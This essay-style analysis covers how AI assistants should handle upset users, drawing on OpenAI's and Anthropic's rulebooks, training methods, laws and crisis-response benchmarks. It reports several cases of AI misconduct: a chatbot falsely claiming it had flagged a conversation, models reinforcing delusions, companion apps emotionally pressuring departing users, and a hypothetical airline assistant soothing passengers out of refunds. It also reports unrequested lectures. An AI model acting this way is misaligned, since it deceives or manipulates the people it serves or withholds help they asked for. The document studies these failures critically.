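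Research on political emotion makes this worry plausible. The University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress* describes a survey of more than 1,000 Americans after the 2016 presidential election, in which those who coped better with the daily stress of politics were less likely to be politically involved. The University of Toronto's *Too upset to stay engaged?* reports that reappraisal made people feel better but was associated with less motivation to change the system that had upset them. These are mostly associations, and people who care less about politics may find it easier to stay calm. Nobody appears to have tested whether an assistant's calming reduces protest.

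The objection applies to other styles of response too. An assistant that mirrored anger would spread outrage just as widely, and one that took every user's side would encourage many unjustified complaints. This is a reason to intervene as little as possible, and to combine calming users with giving them something to do. The psychologist Brett Ford, who worked on these studies, suggests that hope, or joining a group with a shared goal, might keep people involved without relying on negative emotion. For example, an assistant could tell an angry worker how to contact a union.

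### Four harder cases

Suppose a user discovers that their employer has paid them £11 an hour for 35 weeks, at 30 hours a week, when their contract says £13. They are furious and want help with a complaint. Their anger is apt on Srinivasan's account, and complaining to the payroll department is neither rash nor irreversible. The assistant should work out that the employer owes £2,100 and help write a firm letter. Starting with a breathing exercise would treat the anger as the problem. The assistant might suggest removing an insult that would distract from the figures, but the user can reject the suggestion.

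A user writes that their partner has taken their bank card again, and asks for help calming down before he gets home to avoid a row. The assistant would be doing what the user asked, and staying calm may well be safer tonight. But an assistant that only calms the user, week after week, helps them put up with abuse. Srinivasan's criticism of advice that shifts responsibility onto the victim applies here, because the user already treats their own temper as the cause of the trouble.

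The user's own standards also conflict, because the user wants a quiet evening but presumably doesn't want to live like this. The assistant should help with the evening, say plainly that taking the card is wrong and that staying calm won't fix it, and ask whether the user feels safe. It can then offer the number of a domestic abuse service and mention that the partner may be able to see the phone.

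Suppose a user whose father has died asks for help arranging his letters by date and adds that they don't want to talk about how they feel. The user has declined emotional support, so the assistant should help with the letters. A brief "I'm sorry about your father" is ordinary courtesy, but repeatedly asking how they are coping would override a clear request. Only a sign of danger, such as a remark about wanting to join their father, would justify raising the subject again.

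An airline cancels a flight and owes a passenger a £400 refund. The angry passenger complains to the airline's assistant, which apologises warmly, says how stressful this must be and offers a £50 voucher. The passenger calms down and accepts the voucher instead of the refund. They might even rate the conversation highly, although they have lost £350 to the airline.

In this case, calming passengers does not necessarily serve them. Srinivasan observes that people who advise victims against anger are often complicit in the arrangements that make the advice sensible. Here, the airline created both the grievance and the assistant. Commercial products already influence users' feelings in this way, as De Freitas and colleagues found when companion apps put emotional pressure on people who were trying to leave. Whatever the law on manipulation requires, the assistant should state what the airline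 owes before it tries to soothe anyone. The airline could also check whether passengers who calm down recover as much of what they are owed as those who stay angry. If it instead rewards the assistant for ending chats quickly, the assistant will probably talk people out of refunds.

### Three policies

A developer could train an assistant to de-escalate whenever someone is upset, only when the user asks, or only when someone is about to do something rash or harmful. The table shows the likely effects of each policy.

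| Case | Always | Only on request | Only when a rash or harmful act is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with an email to send tonight | Suggests waiting, but also works on the anger | Drafts the email without comment | Suggests waiting |
| Underpaid worker | Softens a justified complaint | Helps with the complaint | Helps with the complaint |
| User whose partner takes their card | Calms them | Calms them, as asked | Helps if it recognises the danger |
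| Mourner sorting letters | Offers unwanted comfort | Sorts the letters | Sorts the letters |
| Passenger owed a refund | Soothes them, to the airline's benefit | Deals with the refund | Deals with the refund |

An assistant should not always de-escalate, because people who are upset do not always need to be calmed. Constant de-escalation would irritate users, as ChatGPT did, and carries the greatest risk of dampening legitimate protest. Its defenders are right that an assistant should never inflame people. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing human-like AI, recommends that systems "regulate rather than mirror affect". An assistant can follow this advice in its own tone without trying to change the user's mood.

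An assistant that waits to be asked before calming a user respects consent, but people who are about to act rashly seldom ask anyone to stop them. It would fail the employee tonight, and could fail someone in much greater danger. It would also accept every request for calm without question, including the one from the user with the abusive partner.

A policy of intervening only when a rash or harmful act is near gets most cases right, but it depends on recognising the danger from text. It would also miss harm that builds up slowly. Allan Brooks's delusion grew over several weeks, and in most of those conversations no such act was imminent. Applied strictly, the policy would even deny comfort to a frightened user who had asked for it. *Situating Vulnerability* recommends that the system interrupt and state the urgency plainly when risk is acute, but that it offer suitable support when the burden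 is sustained, without sending everyone to a crisis line by default.

The third policy is still the best default if the assistant also comforts people who ask for comfort and watches for harm that builds up across conversations. Developers also need to define harm as harm to the user or to other people, and not leave the definition to the operator. Otherwise the airline could count a bad review as harm and instruct its assistant to calm the passenger before they write one.

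## Written rules and training methods

A developer that wants its assistant to step in only when a rash or harmful act is near must write that policy down before anyone can train a model on it or check the result. Developers around the world have begun to publish such documents but have little independent guidance on how to write them, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. Microsoft published its own in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both written at some length about distressed users, in rather different ways.

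### OpenAI's rules of October 2025

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every rule a level of authority, which determines who can switch it off.

| Level | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, for instance to suit the user's age |
| Developer | A business that builds a product on the model |
| User | The user or the business, by saying so explicitly |
| Guideline | The user or the business, even by implication |

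OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. In its example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. This matters for de-escalation because if suggesting a delay were only a guideline, the curt manner of the employee with the email might be enough to override it, whereas with a user-level rule the employee would have to say that they don't want to wait.

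A business outranks its users at both levels. OpenAI gives businesses wide latitude because it trusts that those that restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. Competition does little to protect the passenger who is owed a refund, since they can't take the complaint to another airline's assistant.

Three of the rules deal directly with users in distress.

| Rule | What the assistant should do | Level |
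|---|---|---|
| Do not encourage self-harm, delusions or mania | Let the person feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources if danger is imminent, and never encourage or enable self-harm | Root |
| Support users in mental health discussions | Listen without judging, avoid ending the conversation early, correct misconceptions gently and never claim human experiences | User |
| Respect real-world ties | Support the user's connections with other people and avoid language that encourages isolation or emotional reliance | Root |

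OpenAI added delusions and mania to the first rule in October 2025. The assistant should acknowledge what the person feels without affirming a baseless belief.

The document gives some of its guidance through examples. In one, a user who is depressed after losing a job asks where to buy rope. OpenAI wants the assistant to sympathise about the job and ask directly whether the user is thinking of suicide, and it rejects a reply that simply lists shops. In another, a user writes "I want to shoot someone" and asks where to get a gun. The assistant should decline to help with the gun but offer to listen or to help find someone to talk to. Refusal and de-escalation need separate rules because an assistant could correctly refuse both requests without easing either user's distress.

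When two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. This general provision is sensible for an assistant deciding whether to delete a file, but it fits emotional conversations badly, because an assistant has to send an upset user some reply, and a blank or evasive one can feel like rejection. Rule writers therefore have to decide in advance what "inaction" means in a conversation. Presumably it should mean staying with the person and taking no drastic step.

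### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI revised the document several times over the following year. In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified how the model should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Such a rule might have stopped ChatGPT from telling Allan Brooks that it had flagged his conversation to OpenAI.

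The version of 29 October 2026 reorganises the rules more extensively, grouping them under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. The table draws on two comparisons of the new version with the old one: *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

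| Subject | What happened in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Red lines, including the ban on using models for manipulation | Kept unchanged |
| Levels of authority | Kept, now under faithfulness to human intent |
| Rules for users aged 13 to 17 | Moved into the part on minimising harm |
| Encouraging ties with other people | Appears under human agency, within the limits of the user's own goals |
| Limiting the side effects of the model's actions | Moved from the root level to the user level |
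| "Be warm" and "Love humanity" | Dropped as headings, along with most guidance on style |

The rules on self-harm, delusions and mania probably carried over. The release notes reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* mention adjusted defaults and retired style guidance, but no change to those rules.

The revision discusses a case much like the employee's. OpenAI observes that "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email", and wants the model to raise such considerations and help the user think. But the model must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. The assistant may therefore suggest waiting until nine, but it may not hold back the draft because it predicts the employee will regret sending it.

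A second example concerns a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI counts both placing the order without comment and flatly refusing it as violations. The model should ask whether the user intends to make an exception or would rather wait a little. The example suggests a good way to address much of the worry about paternalism. If the employee had told the assistant in a calm week, "Don't let me email people when I'm furious", a reminder on the night would carry out the employee's own instruction. Few people will think to give such an instruction, but an assistant could offer to remember one once the present trouble has passed.

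OpenAI also warns the model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, which is roughly what users had complained about when ChatGPT told them to take a breath. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. An assistant that followed this rule would not call the manager a bully just because the employee hoped it would.

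Dropping the rule on warmth is more debatable. OpenAI now leaves style and personality mostly to users' preferences. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style and should have become more important. The evidence on warmth training partly supports OpenAI's decision, because models trained to be warm about everything tended to become less honest. But the default tone still matters most for the people least able to change it, such as someone in a panic who will not stop to state a preference.

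Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have answers so obvious that they teach little about difficult cases. The angry email is open to this criticism because the word "regret" makes the answer obvious. A model learns nothing from it about an employee whose accusation is true and who would regret staying silent.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI mostly states rules and their levels, while Anthropic describes the character it hopes Claude will have, explains its reasons, and leaves more to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's October revision increased this difference.

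Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to the immediate request, without being paternalistic. It wants people to return to Claude for the same reason they return to a friend who does them good, not out of compulsion.

Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code and does not want to learn to write it can rely on Claude for it. Claude can also provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The test is attractive because it uses the person's own standards, but it is hard to apply during a conversation. Sophie Rottenberg might have endorsed her nightly talks with "Harry" if asked, but she was hiding from her family the facts that would have changed the answer.

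The constitution also lets a user ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. Someone grieving for their father could say once that they only want to talk, and not hear about counselling again unless signs of risk appeared. Claude should still direct people to emergency services when someone's life is in danger, whatever a business has instructed.

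Anthropic's rules on influence come close to the tests suggested by the philosophers' accounts of manipulation. Claude should appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should be suspicious of any influence of its own that it would not be comfortable disclosing. "Don't send it tonight, for me" would break the first rule. Asking Claude to show care is riskier, because the easiest way for a model to show care is to claim to feel it. An assistant can show care more honestly by asking the employee who else knows about the meeting.

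A rule that names angry emails is easy to check, but it may not help with an angry voice message or a resignation. A general description of good character covers all three, but two people reading the same reply may disagree about whether it was caring. Developers who want both broad coverage and easy checking could keep the general description and add specific rules for the cases they most need to get right.

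### From a written rule to a trained reply

OpenAI has acknowledged since at least 2025 that its production models do not fully reflect its written rules, and Constantin reports that it repeated this in October 2026. Closing the gap takes further training and testing.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes work on three problems: psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. For each, the company followed a process with five steps:

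1. Define the problem by mapping the kinds of harm that could occur.
2. Measure it with tests, real conversations and research on users.
3. Check the definitions and policies with outside mental health experts.
4. Reduce the risk through post-training and changes to the product.
5. Measure again and repeat.

The first step produces what OpenAI calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to a type of conversation and to the replies that are desired and undesired in it. OpenAI uses the guides both to train the model and to grade it, so a mistake in a guide will affect both the training and the test that should reveal the mistake. OpenAI has not published the guides in full. An entry for a conversation like the employee's might look like this.

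| Feature of the reply | Desired | Undesired |
|---|---|---|
| The feeling | Calls it understandable | Ignores it or tells the user to calm down |
| The theory about the manager | Treats it as the user's view | States it as fact or dismisses it |
| The email | Mentions once that it can't be recalled | Refuses to help, or drafts it without comment |
| Other people | Asks whether someone saw what happened | Recommends a therapist for a dispute at work |

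Clinicians then help show the model what a good reply looks like. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts took part in the work released that October. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, and others rated or analysed the answers of different models. OpenAI credits the work with cutting unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%.

Developers can use such material in post-training in two ways. They can train the model to imitate the ideal answers. This teaches tone and structure quickly, but the model may copy surface features, such as opening every reply with the same sympathetic phrase. They can also have the model write several replies to a message, have a person or an LLM judge score them against the guide, and train the model to favour replies like those that scored higher. This can teach the model to handle messages no clinician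 has answered, but it will also learn whatever the scorer rewards by mistake, such as mentioning a crisis line even when doing so is unhelpful.

Developers can also train models on the written rules directly. OpenAI has trained reasoning models to recall the text of relevant safety rules and think them through before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce artificial training conversations and to rank possible replies. Both methods make the exact wording more important, because the model learns from the text itself as well as from people's interpretation of it.

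Some of the behaviour comes from the surrounding product. In 2025 OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. When a separate system detects signs of acute distress, a different model writes the next reply. This lets a company improve how it handles its most delicate conversations without retraining every model. But the user may notice a change of voice just after disclosing something painful. Explaining the change in a sentence would probably do less harm than leaving it unannounced.

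### Safety summaries

A model also needs enough of the conversation to apply a rule about danger. The 2025 Model Spec says that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system drops some of the text and prioritizes keeping the newest and most relevant parts. The dropped text could include a user's remark about wanting to die, or the user could have made that remark in an earlier conversation.

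OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how the company trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a long conversation, so that it interprets a later, ordinary-looking request in light of what the user wrote earlier. The company also introduced safety summaries, which carry such information from one conversation to another.

A safety summary is a short factual note, written by a model trained for safety reasoning, about earlier statements that bear on a serious risk. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern, not to personalise ordinary replies. When a note applies, ChatGPT can de-escalate, withhold dangerous details or point the user to something safer, while still helping with the harmless parts of the request. Psychiatrists and psychologists in OpenAI's clinician network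 advised on when to create a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long the model should consider it.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations written to imitate high-risk situations, and counted how often the model gave the intended safe reply.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk emerging within one long conversation | Improved by 50% | Improved by 16% |
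| Risk emerging across conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | Improved by 39% | Improved by 52% |

These are substantial gains, but OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If the figures are relative, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% of replies or from 60% to 90%, so the model could still be failing in 40% of replies or in only 10%. GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026. OpenAI tested several models to check that the benefit would last as models changed.

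The notes themselves scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a wrong note could make the assistant treat someone as suicidal for days after a model misread a song lyric, and the user would not know why it had become more cautious. OpenAI's announcement does not mention any way for users to read or correct the notes. Under the October 2026 rules, the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and respect users' control over what it remembers. Both protections matter more for safety summaries than for notes about things like a user's favourite food.

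In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This is reassuring about the quality of ordinary replies. But most people in such a test would have no risk for a note to record, so the result can't show how the notes affect someone who was in despair last month and now wants help with a spreadsheet.

The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It is not designed to detect cases like that of Brooks, whose messages over three weeks were mostly excited, or that of a user who asks every Friday for help staying calm before their partner gets home. A policy based on imminent danger misses these slow harms, though the same technique could in principle record them. A note that someone may be in an abusive relationship would be more useful than most, but also more dangerous, because the partner may read the screen. OpenAI says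 it may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, but does not mention either of these cases.

### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly regulated companion chatbots and suicide. They have left the finer points of calming people to developers.

| Law | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | In force since November 2025 | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and reminders that the companion is not human |
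| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A published protocol against suicide and self-harm content, with referrals, and extra protection for minors |
| Illinois's law on AI in therapy | In force since August 2025 | No therapy by AI, although licensed professionals may use it for supporting tasks |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | No harmful manipulation, and no emotion recognition at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons |
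| China's measures on human-like AI services | Draft published in December 2025 | Detection of extreme emotion and dependence, and human takeover when a user declares an intention of suicide |

Whether an assistant counts as a companion can depend on how it handles emotion. New York's definition covers systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking emotional questions that go beyond answering the user, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that only drafts the employee's email does none of this, but one that also asks how they feel, remembers the manager and asks the next day how things went comes much closer to the definition. Both states exempt various business and customer service tools, so the airline's assistant would normally fall outside these laws, even though the airline has a clear motive to calm people.

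Both states make referral the central duty. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued. This count is easy to audit, but it doesn't measure whether anyone followed the referral or felt dismissed by it, so a company could comply fully with an assistant that gives a phone number and changes the subject.

Illinois prohibits AI from providing therapy, so a company that advertised an AI therapist there would clearly break the law and could be fined up to $10,000 per violation. Suggesting that the employee wait until morning is very unlikely to count as therapy. A chatbot that leads a depressed user through weeks of reappraisal exercises is much harder to classify, because the law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

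The EU's ban on manipulation covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The companion apps that role-played grabbing a departing user's arm used manipulative techniques, but delaying someone by a minute would hardly count as significant harm. It is also unclear whether a passenger's loss of £350 would qualify.

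The Act's rule on emotion recognition could affect the employee more directly. It covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so it doesn't cover an assistant that infers anger from typed words. It would generally be illegal for the employer to provide an assistant that infers anger from the employee's voice at work. A developer therefore can't simply add voice analysis to make up for what text fails to convey.

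China's draft goes furthest towards requiring co-regulation. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and comfort users and encourage them to seek help when life or health is at risk. If a user says they intend to attempt suicide, the provider would have to have a person take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This resembles what Holly Wilcox wanted for ChatGPT, and it would face the same problem of scale. Providers would also have to monitor every user's emotional state, which may discourage people who turn to software because they fear that a crisis line will send someone to their door.

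### A draft rule, and where it fails

None of these laws covers what a model should do about the employee. The rule below is an attempt to state the policy of intervening only when someone is close to acting rashly, in words a developer could train on. In OpenAI's scheme it would be a user-level rule, so a user could turn it off by saying so, and the rules on suicide would take priority over it.

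| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The user expresses strong emotion and is about to do something that is hard to undo and could harm them or someone else. |
| Response | Acknowledge the feeling. Say once what can't be undone. Suggest waiting until a definite time, and offer to help meanwhile. |
| Limit | Do not endorse claims about other people's motives, and do not withhold help to make the user wait. |
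| User override | If the user declines to wait, help with the task and do not repeat the suggestion. |
| Stopping condition | Stop when the user has postponed the act or moved on to something else. |

The first problem is the word "expresses" in the trigger. The employee's message describes a humiliating meeting and a plan to email everyone, but names no emotion. Almost any human reader would recognise the anger, but an LLM judge that applied the wording literally could treat the message as only a report of an event and mark a calming reply as uncalled for. Changing "expresses" to "appears to feel" would cover the message, but would also encourage the model to attribute feelings to people who write bluntly. A better trigger would omit emotion and depend on whether the planned act seems to be a reaction to something that has just happened.

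Suppose the assistant recognises the case, acknowledges the feeling and suggests waiting until nine, and the employee answers, "No. Write it." Under the override, the assistant should now help.

But the employee wants the email to say that the manager has been trying to get rid of them from the start. The limit forbids the assistant to endorse claims about motives, but doesn't specify whether writing them for somebody else counts as endorsement. If it does, the assistant will quietly replace the accusation with something milder, which defeats the override. Otherwise, the assistant will write an unproven accusation for several hundred readers. The assistant could instead write "I have felt unwanted since I started" and add a note that explains the change and says the employee can reverse it.

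The stopping condition is also too simple. Suppose that at ten o'clock the employee declines to wait, then puts the draft aside, and at one in the morning writes, "Three drinks in. Sending it now." Read strictly, the override prevents the assistant from mentioning delay again. But the drinking is new and relevant, so the rule should allow another suggestion when circumstances have changed, though not merely because time has passed.

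In harder cases, suggesting a delay can be the wrong response. Suppose a hospital nurse writes, "He's given the wrong dose again and nobody cares. I'm emailing the entire hospital tonight." The nurse is furious, the email is hard to undo, and it could ruin a colleague who may have done nothing wrong. The message meets every condition of the trigger, so the assistant suggests waiting until nine. But if the nurse is right, a patient could receive another wrong dose before then.

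The email contains an urgent warning and a public accusation that can wait, so it is a mistake to treat it as a single act. As the revised rule allows, the assistant should ask whether any patient is at risk now and urge the nurse to ring whoever is in charge of the ward tonight, then help write a factual report.

| Part | Revised wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The user is about to react to a recent event with something that is hard to undo and could harm them or someone else. |
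| Response | Acknowledge the user's situation. If it is unclear whether waiting could hurt anyone, ask. Help at once with whatever is urgent, and suggest a definite time for the rest. |
| Limit | Do not present claims about motives as established. In a draft, point out any change to the user's wording and let them reverse it. Do not withhold help to make them wait. |
| User override | If the user declines to wait, help, and raise delay again only if something relevant has changed. |
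| Stopping condition | Stop when the user has postponed the act or moved on and nothing urgent remains. |

The revision is longer, and each addition requires another judgment that the model could get wrong. The revision also still depends on what the user mentions. If the nurse had written only "He's done it again and I'm telling everyone tonight", the message would look much like the employee's. The assistant could not choose between "wait" and "ring now" without asking what he had done.

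## How recognition and response are tested

An assistant trained on the revised rule can still fail the employee by not noticing that the email is about to go out, or by noticing and responding badly, for instance by refusing to write the draft. Testers need to measure recognition and response separately, because a single score could hide the fact that a model spots every crisis but handles most of them poorly. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) did this with more than 2,000 messages from 12 public sources. Three models sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis, and the researchers scored the models' replies on a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate.

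### Rare crises and false alarms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble.

| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit signs) | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
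| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If these shares have not changed, about 700,000 users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week.

Recognition is much harder when the signs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both figures are assumptions, and fairly generous ones. Among a million users, the results would be as follows.

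| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows signs of suicidal planning | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Does not | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of the flags are correct. Catching all 1,500 cases would raise that figure only to 13%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 57%. For psychosis and mania, which are about half as common, the original detector's flags would be correct about 6% of the time.

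The same arithmetic applies to the prevalence estimates. A company that counted this detector's flags as cases would report that 1.1% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and it accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

False alarms also add up. If a detector checks every message and wrongly flags one in a thousand, someone who sends 100 messages a week has almost a one in ten chance of at least one false alarm that week, assuming the errors are independent.

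The employee's situation is probably easier in this respect, because far more people are about to send an angry email than are planning suicide. If 2% of users were about to do something rash, the original detector would correctly flag 18,000 of them and mistakenly flag 9,800 other people, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be right. The 2% is a guess, and OpenAI's estimates do not cover such acts.

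Most published tests can't show how often a model raises false alarms, because they consist mainly of crises. A model that treated every message as an emergency could score very well on them. They are better at showing what models miss. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes the company Mpathic's tests of six leading models. For the suicide test, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) extended clinician-labelled detection tests to domestic violence, child abuse, rape and sexual harassment.

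### What a false alarm costs the user

There seems to be little research on how false alarms affect ordinary users. The harm must depend largely on what the system does next.

| What the system does | Likely cost to a user who was in no danger |
|---|---|
| Asks what they meant | A few seconds and perhaps some annoyance |
| Gives crisis numbers in place of an answer | The task is still undone, and the assistant seems not to have followed |
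| Keeps a safety note | More cautious replies for days, with no obvious reason |
| Alerts a friend or the emergency services | Embarrassment, a frightened friend or a police visit |

A user who receives a crisis number after writing "this job is killing me" may choose their words more carefully from then on, which would make them harder to help if they were ever in real danger.

A detector that is right 12% of the time can therefore justify asking a question but not calling the police. Asking also helps separate true cases from false alarms. Suppose the assistant asks all 11,335 flagged users, and 80% of those in danger confirm it, while 5% of the others seem to. That leaves 1,080 true cases and about 500 false ones, so roughly two in three are correct. But the system would still miss 420 people in danger. The detector never flagged 150 of them, and the other 270 denied it when asked. As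 Sophie Rottenberg's case shows, people may tell one listener and not another, so an assistant shouldn't treat a "no" as final if the warning signs continue.

### What OpenAI's scores show

For the October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI published results from automated tests and from clinicians. Each automated test contained more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Area | Automated score, August version | Automated score, October version | Clinicians' finding against GPT-4o |
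|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer undesired replies |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer |

The improvement appears much larger in the automated tests than in the clinicians' assessments. For psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8% in the automated tests, a reduction of 89%, while clinicians found a reduction of 39%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the automated tests compared the new model with the previous GPT-5 and the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

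The choice of test cases also explains some of the jump. OpenAI built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were handling badly. If a model gave a bad reply 20% of the time by chance, and a tester collected only the conversations in which it did, the model would score zero on them at first and about 80% on a second attempt without having improved. OpenAI's failures were surely more systematic than this, and the clinicians' ratings point to real progress. Still, the August version's 27% is a poor measure of how it performed in ordinary use, as OpenAI itself points out.

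The measured improvement from the same update also depends on the test. In the announcement, the score rose from 77% to 91%. Scores on two older self-harm tests rose less, from 87% to 93% for conversations about intent and from 81% to 89% for requests for instructions.

The main measure in the technical addendum is whether a reply avoided content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The addendum's scores for mental health and emotional reliance are almost identical to those in OpenAI's announcement, which describes them as compliance with "desired behavior". If these are the same tests, as they appear to be, a reply that avoided forbidden content could pass without helping the user.

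The clinicians who rated replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. How good this is depends on how many replies were bad. If half were bad, two raters guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, and 74% agreement, the middle of the range, would be moderately good. If only a fifth were bad, raters guessing in those proportions would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be barely better than chance. OpenAI calls the agreement fair. A model that scores 92% has therefore learned OpenAI's definition of a good reply, which many clinicians might have written differently.

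One of OpenAI's published examples shows how much room there is to disagree about a response. A user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and begs for help. The model's reply follows the advice to accept the distress without confirming the belief. It acknowledges the fear, says clearly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests people to talk to. But the reply is more than 300 words long, while the successful crisis counsellors in Althoff and colleagues' data wrote about 16 words at a time. It also includes a five-step grounding exercise and several bulleted lists, and asks what frightens the user most only at the very end.

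Company scores like these are useful for checking whether a new model is worse than the last one at things the company already knows about. They can't show how often users receive bad replies, how one company's assistant compares with another's, or whether anybody was better off a week later.

OpenAI has since broadened its tests with MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released in September 2026. OpenAI says most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies, and this one also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships, which is much closer to the employee's case. The benchmark is open, so outsiders can run it on other companies' models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report known as a system card, includes MentalHealthBench alongside tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. The *Addendum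 to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later the same month, also includes both.

### Outside tests of crisis replies

Transluce, which evaluates AI models independently, published one of the largest outside tests in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models released since May 2024. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that the team had defined with over 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real users talk about mental health, which made the simulations more realistic.

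The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Studies of GPT-4o, including some of the most alarming ones, therefore describe a problem that developers have since reduced. But a model that reinforces a delusion in a third of such conversations is still dangerous for someone like Allan Brooks. The range also shows that some developers have made much more progress than others.

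Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some models would still help with a farewell note, as ChatGPT eventually did for Rottenberg. An assistant making the same mistake would polish the employee's email without mentioning who will receive it.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scores what models say in 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, about ten on average, which a model drafted and a clinician revised heavily and weighted from 1 to 20. The tested model's score is the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight. If asking about suicide carried a weight of 20, naming a crisis line 12 and acknowledging the feeling 8, a reply that did everything except name the crisis line would score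 28 out of 40, or 70%.

The median score among 25 models was 71.4%, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The clinicians' own reference answers scored 98.7%, though the clinicians could see the criteria while writing them.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Respond with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
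| Identify the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give resources the user can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

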